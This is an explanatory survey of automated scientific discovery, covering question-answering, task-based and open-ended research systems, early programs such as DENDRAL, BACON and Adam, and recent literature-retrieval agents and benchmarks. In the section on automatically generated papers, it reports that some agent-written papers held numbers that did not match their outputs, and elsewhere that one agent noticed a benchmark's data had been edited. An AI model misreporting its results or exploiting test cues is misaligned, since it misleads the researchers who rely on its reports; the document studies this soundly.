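# Automated scientific discovery systems: from question answering to end-to-end research

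## Three kinds of system and how they differ

Automated scientific discovery is the use of computer programs to do scientists' work, such as answering technical questions, running experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to study next. The first such programs date from the 1960s. Most of today's systems rely on a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write prose, computer code and mathematics. Systems differ widely in how much of the research they do. In question answering, a person poses a question and already knows the answer. In a predefined task, a person sets the goal, the data and the measure of success, and the system has to find a method. In open discovery, the system must also choose the question, and nobody knows the answer beforehand.

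### One problem in three forms

Programs that recognise things in pictures or sounds learn from labelled examples, and in any large collection some of the labels are wrong, or "noisy". Label smoothing, a common training technique, makes each label less certain. In a collection of photographs of dogs, cats and deer, a photograph of a dog would normally have the label (1, 0, 0). With a smoothing rate of 0.3, the trainer takes away 30% of that weight and spreads it evenly over all three animals, giving (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A researcher might ask whether label smoothing still helps when many labels are wrong.

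In that form, the question has a known answer, which *To Smooth or Not?* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) derives for two classes where a label is equally likely to be wrong in either direction. If e is the share of wrong labels and s is the smoothing rate that works best on clean labels, the rate that recovers the result of clean training is (s − 2e) / (1 − 2e). If s is 0.2, smoothing helps as long as fewer than 10% of the labels are wrong. At 30% the formula gives −1, which is the opposite of smoothing because the stated class gets more than its full weight and the other class gets a negative weight. An examiner can turn those numbers into a question, store −1 as the answer and mark many systems in seconds.

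The same problem became a predefined task in 2019 on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. *Audio tagging with noisy labels and minimal supervision* (Fonseca, Plakal and colleagues, 2019) describes the set-up. Entrants received 4,970 sound clips with labels that people had checked, and 19,815 more with labels from an automatic classifier, many of them wrong. They had to build a program that ranks 80 everyday sounds by how likely each is to occur in a new clip. The organisers also fixed the score. For each true label, they calculated the share of correct labels among those ranked at or above it, then averaged these shares over all true labels. A perfect score is 1. Entrants could choose whether to smooth the labels, and the organisers ranked them only by score.

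In the loosest version, the system is asked to find something worth publishing about noisy labels. Something close to this happened in 2025 with The AI Scientist, an end-to-end pipeline, meaning a system that goes from an idea through experiments to a written paper. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), Yamada, Lange and colleagues gave it the broad theme of a conference workshop, the limitations of deep learning, and one of the papers they submitted was about label noise. In a review reproduced in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the reviewer found that paper's question intriguing but could not see how the experiments supported the main claim, and recommended a clear rejection. A marking program could not have made this judgment, because the system had chosen the question and the measurements itself and there was nothing to compare them with.

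| Who supplies it | Question answering | Predefined task | Open discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A person | A person | The system, usually within a field that a person names |
| Method | The system | The system | The system |
| Measure of success | A person, as an answer key | A person, as a scoring program | The system, when it designs its experiments |
| Final judgement | A comparison with the key | The score on data the system has not seen | Reviewers, readers and repeat experiments |

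Some work falls between the last two columns. In program search, a person sets the goal and supplies a scorer (a program that scores any candidate solution numerically without human judgement), but nobody knows how good the best solution could be. A system that beats the best known score has found something new, although a person chose the question. For noisy labels, the system could search for a rule for adjusting labels that outperforms every published one on a given test. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), counts systems that work this way, such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, among the clearest successes so far.

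Other systems and tasks also mix these kinds. Agent Laboratory, a 2025 system, takes a research idea from a person and does the rest of the work, through to the report. In replication, an agent tries to reproduce a published result, so the target is known, but the work is much like research.

### Models, data and comparisons

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as a search or a piece of code, and the software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to generate the next step. The software around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and order of steps, is called the scaffold, and the language model is called the base model.

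The scaffold can matter as much as the model. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o in three scaffolds on 75 past Kaggle competitions. It reached medal standard in 8.7% of attempts with a scaffold called AIDE, 4.4% with a second and 0.8% with a third. AIDE uses tree search, which means it tries several versions of a program, keeps the best and branches from them. It kept prompting the model for improvements until it reached the 24-hour limit or had tried 500 versions, while the other two scaffolds tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes. The percentages are now out of date, but a tenfold gap between scaffolds is a good reason to attribute any result to the model and scaffold together.

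*MLE-bench* is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. In machine learning, such comparisons depend on keeping three sets of data apart. The program learns from the training data. Developers use the validation data to choose between versions of the program, and they leave the test data alone until the end. This separation guards against overfitting, in which a program, or a developer who tries many versions, can adapt to the accidents of particular examples and then do worse on new ones. Kaggle shows entrants a public ranking based on one part of the test data and decides the contest with a private ranking based on another part. Chan and colleagues found that entries sometimes overfit to the public ranking, so they used the private one. Fonseca and colleagues chose the settings of their own example system on the public part of the test data, which in effect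 made it validation data. They then reported scores on the whole test set, so those scores are probably slightly too high.

Their example system was a baseline, a reference result that new methods have to beat. It scored 0.542 when trained on the checked clips alone and 0.312 when trained on the noisy clips alone. Training on both gave 0.522, so adding almost 20,000 noisy clips to the checked ones lowered the score. Anyone who took 0.312 as the baseline could present a mediocre method as a large advance, so careful readers check the choice of baseline early. The baseline also used label smoothing, along with several other techniques, and a researcher can't tell from the score how much the smoothing contributed. To find out, they would run an ablation, which means training the system again without smoothing, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the scores.

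In peer review, other researchers in a field read a paper, usually before publication, and recommend whether to accept it. Machine learning researchers publish mostly through conferences, many of which have smaller workshops with lower standards for acceptance. At ICLR 2025, one of the leading conferences, the main programme accepted 32% of submissions, and the workshop that received The AI Scientist's papers accepted 70%, according to Yamada and colleagues.

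### Why the kinds are easy to confuse

The same base model can be used in any kind of system. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model's results in one setting predict its results in the next. Models first answered 1,125 questions tied to steps in real research projects. Some of the same models then worked through eight whole projects, in which a model proposes candidates, a simulation or other program evaluates them, and the model revises its proposals over many rounds.

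Models' scores on questions often matched their performance on the related research projects, but not always. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on questions about retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a molecule to the ingredients that could make it. But when the task was to plan complete routes, the leading models kept proposing invalid molecules or reactions and did no better than older specialised programs. The best language model on that project was GPT-4o, which was older and did less reasoning. No model did well on questions about transition-metal complexes, which are compounds built around a metal atom, yet three models found the best candidate among 1.37 million within 100 proposals.

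These models are from 2025, and the project tests used a single search strategy, so the particular rankings may not last. The exceptions in both directions seem harder to explain away. If projects were just a harder version of the questions, we would expect models to do consistently worse on them, and they did not. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap from a research community, treats the gap between closed questions and open research as the main constraint on the field.

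Part of the gap arises because the chance of completing a task falls with each added step. *AstaBench* (2025) is a set of benchmarks with separate scores for reading literature, writing code, analysing data and completing a whole study. Its hardest tasks typically take 10 to 15 steps. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) reports that earlier agents completed up to about 70% of the individual steps but almost never a whole task. If steps fail independently, an agent that succeeds at 70% of steps will complete a twelve-step task about 1.4% of the time. At 95% per step, it would do so 54% of the time, so a moderate gain in reliability can look like a sudden new ability.

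A finished paper causes a different confusion, because people expect a paper to have a finding behind it. According to Ding and colleagues, an automatically generated paper may instead rest on a weak baseline, a run that nobody can reproduce, an invented citation, or one lucky result picked from many attempts. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three general-purpose coding agents write 117 computer-science papers. They first had a language model score the manuscripts alone, with instructions to judge them as a conference reviewer would. The best agent averaged 5.45 out of 10, level with the 5.42 average for human submissions to ICLR. Then they had agents review the papers with access to the artefacts (the code, logs and raw outputs). The average fell by 0.85, and in the end none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. Some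 of that fall may come from the change of reviewer, but the researchers also inspected the papers themselves and found reported numbers that did not match the outputs, and experiments too small to support their conclusions.

The word "autonomous" usually means that no person stepped in while the system was running. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, grades autonomy from 0 to 5. A level 3 system selects and runs its own experiments, but people set the question and the range of possible experiments. Only a level 5 system would identify important problems by itself. King wants autonomy reported separately from capability and from the importance of the results, because a level 3 system may make a major discovery and a level 5 system may produce trivial work. However, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

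In practice, a person nearly always helps choose the problem or material. In 21 of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, a human contributed at one or more points, for example by setting the topic or supplying starting code. With The AI Scientist, people chose the area of research and selected the most promising outputs at each stage, but did not edit the papers. The labels are also hard to apply consistently. When a second person graded ten of the 24 systems for autonomy using only the abstracts, the grades matched the original ones for only five.

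### Ways to check a result, and what they cost

Ding and colleagues rank checks by how hard they are for a system to pass without being right. Programs that verify mathematical proofs come first, then tests that run code, then physical measurements. Human experts rank much lower, and a model's opinion of its own work comes last. The ranking reflects each check's independence, not its importance, and many important questions can be tested only with the weaker checks.

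Answer keys are easy to use but take a lot of work to make. A panel of specialists had to agree on each of the 1,125 questions that Song and colleagues collected. Keys also contain mistakes. Normally a key can only cover what somebody already knows, but researchers can get around this by creating artificial data. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) describes 15 large synthetic datasets with 351 cause-and-effect relations hidden in them. A system receives the data and one outcome, such as whether a customer leaves, and has to decide what to investigate. The best system recovered 51% of the hidden relations, and 47% of its claims were correct. However, it could only recover relations that the designers had thought to include.

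With a scorer, the main demand becomes computing time. An attempt at one *MLE-bench* competition can occupy a graphics processor for 24 hours, so three attempts at all 75 take up to 5,400 hours. A good score can also come from a wrong mechanism or a weakness in the scorer. Among tools similar to scorers, proof checkers are the strictest. Lean, the best known, accepts a proof only if every step follows, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that mathematics and other formal fields may speed up first for this reason. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the informal one.

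Reviewers can judge things that no program can score, including whether a question was worth asking, but they are not very consistent. In a 2021 experiment at another leading conference, NeurIPS, human reviewers' agreement on which papers to accept was 0.66 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Reviewers are also scarce. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) starts from the problem that AI systems can produce candidate results faster than experts can examine them. The work of checking also has to be repeated. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while everyone who wants to rely on it has to reconstruct it. Automated reviewers are far cheaper, but the one that Zhang and colleagues tried separated accepted from rejected human-written papers by only 0.25 points, compared with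 1.52 for human reviewers.

Testing a claim about molecules, materials or patients eventually requires a laboratory experiment or a clinical trial. This takes equipment, materials and staff, and in medicine also the slow recruitment of patients. Interpreting the measurements can also go wrong. In 2023, A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, was reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned how it had identified them.

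The most direct way to check whether a paper describes what the system did is to inspect the artefacts, for example by comparing reported numbers with the output files. This is slow work. The 117 papers cost about $9 each to produce, and two of the researchers then read every one alongside its code and results. They checked only integrity and left novelty to the reviewers, because log files can't show whether an idea is new. Inspection also requires access to the artefacts. Of the 24 systems in the survey by Ding and colleagues, 20 came with public code, but only 9 came with the random seeds or execution records an outsider would need to retrace a run.

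## Discovery programs before language models (1965 to 2022)

Long before language models, researchers wrote programs that proposed scientific hypotheses and tested them against data. Each program could express only one kind of hypothesis, such as a diagram of a molecule, an algebraic formula or a claim that a certain gene produces a certain enzyme. This restriction made hypotheses easy for a computer to generate and check, but it also meant that people made many of the important choices before the program started.

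### DENDRAL

DENDRAL, one of the earliest of these programs, began at Stanford University in 1965. It was designed to work out a molecule's structure (which atoms connect to which) from the output of a mass spectrometer. This instrument fires electrons at a sample to break its molecules into charged fragments, then produces a chart, called a mass spectrum, of how common the fragments of each mass are. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, trace the choice of problem to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who was involved in NASA's plans to look for life on Mars and wanted to identify compounds that were not in any catalogue.

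Chemists can predict roughly how a given molecule will break, but no formula turns a spectrum back into a molecule. DENDRAL therefore generated candidate structures and tested them. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) describes the program's three phases. It first searched the spectrum for clues and made two lists, one of groups of atoms that were probably present and one of groups that could not be. It then listed every structure that had the right atoms and was consistent with both lists. Finally, it predicted a spectrum for each candidate, discarded those that conflicted with the real spectrum and ranked the rest by how well they matched.

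In the last phase, for example, the program might compare two candidates with the formula C₆H₁₂O, both ketones with unbranched chains. Ketones are molecules in which a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen sits between two other carbon atoms. One rule that a chemist gave the programmers is that a ketone tends to break on either side of that central carbon. If the central carbon has two carbons on one side and three on the other, the rule predicts fragments with masses of 57 and 71. If it has one and four, the rule predicts 43 and 85. A spectrum with a strong peak at 71 and nothing at 85 eliminates the second candidate.

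The method depends on the list of candidates being complete. DENDRAL's designers proved that their algorithm produces every possible structure exactly once, so the right answer could be missing only if a stated constraint or a prediction had excluded it. In a demonstration that Lindsay and colleagues reproduce, a chemist enters the formula C₁₂H₁₄O and nine further facts, and the program returns 47 structures. As a shortcut, the team also tried starting from one candidate and adjusting it until its predicted spectrum matched. This failed because a tiny change in a molecule can alter its spectrum drastically, so a near miss gave little guidance about what to change.

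Users could inspect every step. Lindsay and colleagues expected the program to record its starting conditions, its intermediate conclusions and a trace of its reasoning. Buchanan and colleagues describe an early session in which the program predicted peaks that a chemist could not explain. The programmer switched on a display of which functions had run and what each had returned, and the two traced the error largely to the programmer's misunderstanding of a chemical rule. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with agents based on language models, whose behaviour comes from statistical regularities that nobody can inspect in the same way.

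DENDRAL performed respectably in a small test against two graduate students and a postdoctoral researcher. It was the only one to single out the correct structure on one problem, but missed it on another. It took two to five minutes per problem, compared with 15 to 40 for the chemists. But few chemists adopted it. Lindsay and colleagues think it was useful only when it narrowed the possibilities to between about a dozen and a hundred. With fewer, the chemist could probably have solved the problem alone, and with a thousand the problem was still unsolved.

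### BACON and Kepler's third law

DENDRAL applied chemical knowledge that experts had supplied. BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley began in the 1970s, was meant to find laws in numbers with almost no knowledge of the subject. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give its three basic rules for two columns of numbers. If both rise together, BACON computes their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it computes their product. If a column is nearly constant, it proposes that the column is always constant. BACON applies the same rules to each new column of ratios or products, so it can build up complicated expressions.

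Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to its period, P, the time it takes to complete an orbit. Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, reprint the figures used to demonstrate BACON's first version:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
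| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is 1 for all three planets. The program proposes that D³/P² is constant, which is Kepler's third law.

These planets are invented, and BACON's creators acknowledged choosing the numbers to fit the law exactly. People had also decided to compare distance and period, and had left out everything else astronomers knew about the planets. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, argues that most of the discovery lay in these choices. He points out that the formula P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10 fits the same three planets perfectly. BACON missed it because its rules led to products and ratios. With so few data points, the choice of law depended on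 the rules as much as on the data.

Adding a real planet to the data would have ruled out Heeffer's formula. Mercury's distance from the Sun is 0.387 times the Earth's, and the formula gives it an orbital period slightly below zero. His objection is therefore stronger against the demonstration than against the method. He also objects that Kepler didn't work this way. Kepler had the necessary observations for 17 years before he found the law, and he usually started from an idea about geometrical or musical proportions and then checked it against the observations.

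*Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports an experiment in which 14 people received data equivalent to Kepler's without being told what the numbers represented. Four found the law using search strategies similar to BACON's, so the program's method does resemble something people do. But if several people could find the law once they had the right two columns of data, much of Kepler's difficulty probably lay in getting to those columns.

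Later versions of BACON could handle more variables. For a gas, the program might receive 27 measurements of volume V, covering three values each of pressure P, temperature T and amount M. It first holds T and M fixed and finds that PV is constant. It then varies T and finds that PV is a linear function of T, aT + b. Finally, it varies M and finds that a = M and b = 273M in suitable units, which gives PV = M(T + 273), a form of the ideal gas law. Langley's *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* lists Coulomb's law, Ohm's law and Galileo's laws for the pendulum among the program's other rediscoveries.

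BACON also worked through every combination of values that the user had suggested, whatever it had found so far, and it could not work out where a law stopped applying. A successor, FAHRENHEIT, chose some of its own measurements. After finding a law, it increased a variable in steps that doubled in size until the law failed, then repeatedly halved the gap to locate the boundary. For a law about mixing hot and cold substances, it could find the temperatures beyond which the law broke down. However, it ran these experiments in a simulation.

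BACON's basic method still works fairly well on small problems. Miller and Banerjee rebuilt BACON and compared it with PySR, a modern program that searches for equations. On small, noisy gas-law datasets, BACON's equation predicted the true volumes with roughly a tenth of PySR's error, apparently because averaging at each stage removed much of the noise. PySR did better on larger and more complicated problems.

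### Inventing concepts and finding laws of motion

AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the mid-1970s, chose which mathematical ideas to explore, whereas a person supplied the problem for the systems described so far. *Discovery in Mathematics as Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1976) presents it as a model of one part of mathematical research, developing new concepts under the guidance of many heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM started with about 100 concepts, such as sets, lists and equality. Some heuristics generalised, specialised and combined these to produce new ones, and others rated how interesting the results were. AM arrived at natural numbers, multiplication and prime numbers, and at the conjecture that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way.

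The dispute is about how much of this was already present in AM's notation. AM stored concepts as short programs in Lisp, a programming language with mathematical roots. Its test for whether two lists are equal compared their first items and then did the same for the rest. Deleting the comparison of first items leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of a number. Small random changes break most programs, but a small change to a mathematical definition in Lisp often produces another meaningful one. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown came to see this close match between notation and subject as an important reason for AM's success. They also thought AM stalled because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

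By 2009, computers were fast enough to search far larger collections of equations. In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson recorded the motion of real oscillators and pendulums, including a double pendulum, whose movement is chaotic. Their program looked for quantities that stay constant as a system moves. It started with random equations built from basic operations such as addition, multiplication and sine, kept those that scored best, and altered and recombined them over many generations.

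Some expressions stay constant for every possible motion. The sum sin²x + cos²x always equals 1, for example, so it gives no information about a pendulum's motion. Schmidt and Lipson therefore tested whether each equation correctly predicted how one variable changes relative to another. The sum sin²x + cos²x fails this test because it makes no such prediction. By contrast, if a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k has position x, velocity v and constant energy ½mv² + ½kx², then v must change with x at a rate of −kx/(mv), which the program can compare with the recorded motion.

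The program returned a short list of equations that balanced accuracy against simplicity, including known energy laws and equations of motion. People had chosen which variables to record and which mathematical operations to allow, and they still had to recognise which equations were physically meaningful.

### Adam and Eve

*The Automation of Science* (2009), published in the journal *Science*, describes Adam, a "robot scientist" that did its own laboratory work. Ross King and colleagues built Adam to study enzymes in baker's yeast. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction. The team targeted orphan enzymes, which yeast appears to have although nobody has identified the genes responsible.

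Adam had a computer model of yeast metabolism and access to databases of genes from other species. To find which yeast gene might encode a particular enzyme, it looked up genes for that enzyme in other species and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match gave a hypothesis that the matching yeast gene encodes that enzyme. Adam then used the model to predict which nutrients would affect a yeast strain lacking that gene differently from normal yeast. It took the strain from a freezer, grew both kinds of yeast with and without those nutrients, measured their growth repeatedly and analysed the growth curves. It could start more than a thousand such experiments a day and needed technicians mainly to supply materials and remove waste.

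In 2004, King's group tested an earlier version of the system on a small part of yeast metabolism where the answers were already known. The system chose experiments by weighing their cost against how well they would separate the remaining hypotheses. It reached a given accuracy for about a third of the cost of always running the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth of the cost of choosing at random. Its choices were about as good as people's.

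Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes, and its growth measurements confirmed 12 at the 5% significance level. About one in 20 false hypotheses would pass at that level by chance, so chance alone is unlikely to explain 12 confirmations. Growth is indirect evidence, though, because removing a gene can slow a cell's growth for many reasons. The researchers therefore checked some conclusions by hand. They purified the proteins made by three genes that Adam had linked to one enzyme, and all three catalysed the expected reaction. They also searched the literature and found that six of the 20 hypotheses already had strong support. Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans because its database was incomplete. Automated research systems still have this problem, because they can check novelty only against the records they have.

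King's group built a second robot, Eve, to look for drugs. Ordinary automated screening tests every compound in a collection. Eve tests some of them, retests the promising ones to rule out errors, and fits a statistical model that relates a compound's structure to its activity. It then uses the model to choose which compounds to test next. In 2018 the group reported that it had used Eve to help show that triclosan, an ingredient of some toothpastes, blocks an enzyme that malaria parasites need. Researchers combined Eve with language models in 2026.

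### The limits of a fixed language

Adam and Eve closed the loop between hypothesis and experiment in a real laboratory, where each result could change what the robot did next without a person deciding. The earlier programs also ran closed loops, but on stored data, in simulations or, in AM's case, entirely within mathematics.

In every case, people had fixed the language in which the program could state a hypothesis. *Searching for What Matters* notes that Adam and Schmidt and Lipson's program both worked with variables and families of hypotheses defined in advance. DENDRAL could list every candidate, and Adam could derive a precise prediction from each hypothesis, because both programs used statements with exact meanings. But a program could not propose anything its language could not express. Adam could link a gene to an enzyme, but it could not decide that some other question about yeast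 was more important. BACON could find a law for mixing water at different temperatures, but it could not state that the law fails when the water freezes. Zytkow had to write FAHRENHEIT before a program could state that limit.

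## Systems that answer science questions (2022 to 2026)

Language models can work with any statement people can write down, which removed the restriction on what a program could express. They also made it harder to tell where a conclusion came from. When a language model answers a science question correctly, it may have learned the answer in training, just found it in a paper, or worked it out from data a person supplied. The answer looks the same in all three cases, so researchers need different tests to tell them apart.

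### Answers from memory

The best-known test of a model's scientific "memory", meaning what it absorbed during training, is GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option multiple-choice questions to be hard to look up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing, despite spending over half an hour on average with full access to the web. It reports that people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after discounting errors identified later.

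Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts got right and most non-experts got wrong. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that tests models, includes a sample question about two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The task is to choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist clearly tell the states apart. The energy of a state that lasts for a time t is uncertain by roughly ħ/t, where ħ is a physical constant of about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. For the shorter-lived state, the uncertainty is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger. Someone who knew only that larger differences are easier to detect could have picked the same option without this calculation, which is a general weakness of multiple-choice tests.

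GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-3.5, from the model family behind the first version of ChatGPT in 2022, scored 31%. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50%, and o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 73%. By September 2026 the top score was 95%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models because there was so little room for improvement. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, from another testing company, Artificial Analysis, lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, or about seven questions missed.

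Artificial Analysis lists the experts' 65% next to these scores, but that figure comes from the full set of 448 questions. Experts should do better on Diamond, because its creators kept only questions that experts had answered correctly. The questions have also been public since 2023, so later models may have been trained on some of them.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 theoretical physics problems with unpublished answers for *TheoPhysEval*. They asked specialists for hard problems whose answers are easy to check but can't be guessed. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed the conditions. For example, one paper had studied a relative of a black hole in five-dimensional spacetime, and the new problem asks for the equivalent result in four dimensions. The solver has to find the paper, rework its equations and solve them numerically,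 taking care near points where they break down. The work took one of the paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

With web search and tools for running code, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the three other agents solved between 21 and 34. No agent solved the problem Astra missed, which gives a curve and asks for the differential equation that produces it. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answers turned out to be right.

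Without web search, Astra and Opus 5.5 each solved 46 problems. Some of the problems depend on formulas or notation from a particular paper, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. The final answers were not in the literature, so memory can't be the whole explanation. The agents seem to have recalled the methods and used them in new calculations. Each agent attempted the set only once per condition, so differences of a few problems could be due to chance. Some specialists had also used AI tools while preparing their solutions, which could have leaked a few answers.

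Models scored lower on *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Five models fully solved between 49% and 68% of 63 problems that required deriving published results. On 43 problems that altered the theoretical conditions, they solved between 19% and 74% without tools. The grading may be one reason for the lower scores, since PHYRD has a marking scheme for each part of a problem. Even when models had tools, the remaining faults included missing arguments, which a check of the final number would not catch.

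### Answers from retrieved papers

A model that relies only on its training data has no information about papers published after its training. It may also hallucinate, or state something false as fact, including by citing papers that do not exist. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software finds relevant text and adds it to the model's input, and the model then writes an answer based on that text.

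PaperQA2, a 2024 system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, answers science questions using scientific papers. It turns the question into keywords, searches for papers and splits their text into passages. It then converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and keeps the 30 passages closest to the question. A language model summarises what each passage contributes to the question and scores its relevance. A model then uses the highest-scoring summaries to write an answer with citations. PaperQA2 can also follow the references of a useful paper, or look for later papers that cite it. Because it is an agent, it can search again with new keywords when the first attempt finds too little.

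In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) ran ablations to see which steps of their system mattered. Accuracy fell when they forced the system through a fixed sequence of steps or fed the final model raw passages instead of summaries. The summaries helped only if a strong model wrote them. When GPT-3.5 wrote them, the system did worse than with no summaries.

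The comparison of PaperQA2 with people used 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings that appear in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract. Every question included an option to say there was not enough information to answer. Nine people who had or were working towards a doctorate in biology or a related science each answered a share of the questions. They had about a week, could use any online tool, and earned between $3 and $12 per question depending on their performance.

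PaperQA2 and the human experts answered about the same share of all questions correctly (66.0% and 67.7%), but PaperQA2 was right on 85.2% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 73.8% for the experts. In every 100 questions, PaperQA2 got about 66 right and 12 wrong and declined 22, while the experts got about 68 right and 24 wrong and declined 8. PaperQA2's advantage was that it declined many of the questions it would probably have got wrong. This is valuable in a research assistant, but it is less than the word "superhuman" in the paper's title suggests.

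Skarlinski and colleagues also used PaperQA2 to write encyclopaedia articles about 240 human genes. Experts checked statements without knowing whether they came from PaperQA2 or from Wikipedia's articles on the same genes. They found that the citation failed to support the statement in 13.5% of cases for PaperQA2 and 24.9% for Wikipedia.

In another experiment, PaperQA2 looked for contradictions between papers, and experts' agreement with it depended on how they checked its work. Experts who saw PaperQA2's reasoning agreed with 70% of the contradictions it reported. Other experts then judged a mixture of claims from the same passages without seeing the reasoning. They agreed with each other 76% of the time but with the system only 60%. Skarlinski and colleagues suspect the system was overconfident.

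OpenScholar, from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and others, answers broader questions that require several papers. Its store holds 45 million open-access papers, divided into more than 200 million passages (Asai, He and colleagues, *OpenScholar*, 2024). The system retrieves passages from this store, adds results from two online searches, and uses a second model to rank everything by relevance. A language model then drafts an answer, writes up to three comments on what the draft lacks, searches again if a comment requires it, and revises. Finally, it checks that claims that need a citation have one.

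Asai and colleagues found that when GPT-4o answered from memory, 78% to 90% of the papers it cited did not exist. They scored citations from 0 to 100 on a measure that combines how many statements have adequate support with how many citations support the statement they are attached to. On computer science questions, GPT-4o scored 0.1, the small version of OpenScholar scored 47.9, and PaperQA2 scored 48.0. In the other fields, PaperQA2 was level with OpenScholar or slightly ahead. OpenScholar scored higher for the content of its answers, 51.1 to 45.6, and cost about a third of a cent per question, compared with at least 30 cents for PaperQA2. Asai and colleagues had to run PaperQA2 without access to paywalled papers, which may have lowered its scores.

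Sixteen scientists also compared OpenScholar's answers with ones that doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers had spent about an hour writing. They preferred the small version's answer 51% of the time and the GPT-4o version's 70% of the time, even though the GPT-4o version had lower citation scores in three of the four sets of questions. Something other than citations must have influenced them, and length is a likely candidate. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026), OpenScholar's answers ran to 706 or 1,447 words, depending on the version, while the experts' ran to 424.

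Even a perfect citation score would only mean that the cited papers support the answer, and those papers may be wrong or out of date. For example, PaperQA2 found a contradiction between two studies of the same protein in bowel cancer, with one linking it to longer survival and the other to shorter survival.

### Answers from a supplied dataset

Researchers often have to draw conclusions from data that nobody has analysed before. A benchmark can test this ability by giving an agent a dataset and a question, but a correct answer is informative only if the agent got it from the data. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) use the term "evidence grounding" to mean that an answer is derived from the supplied data and changes when those data change.

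They tested it mainly on BAISBench, which has 193 multiple-choice questions based on 41 published single-cell studies. These studies measure how active each gene is in large numbers of individual cells. In *HeurekaBench* (2026), GPT-5 had already answered 53% of BAISBench's questions without any data, which gave reason to doubt that agents needed the data. A language model had written the questions from the published papers, and nobody had checked them against the data.

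Zhang and Li found 22 questions that could be answered with a single statistic calculated from the data files. For four of these, the data did not support the benchmark's answer, and in one case the relevant gene was missing from the files. Excluding these left 18 questions from 13 studies. For each question, they made three altered copies of the data. The first shuffled and renamed parts of the data without changing the evidence. The second removed the evidence, for example by deleting a gene. The third reversed the evidence so that it supported a different option. They recalculated the statistic on every copy to confirm that the edit had worked. They also removed clues that the files had been edited, because one agent had detected an edit from an old file name during development.

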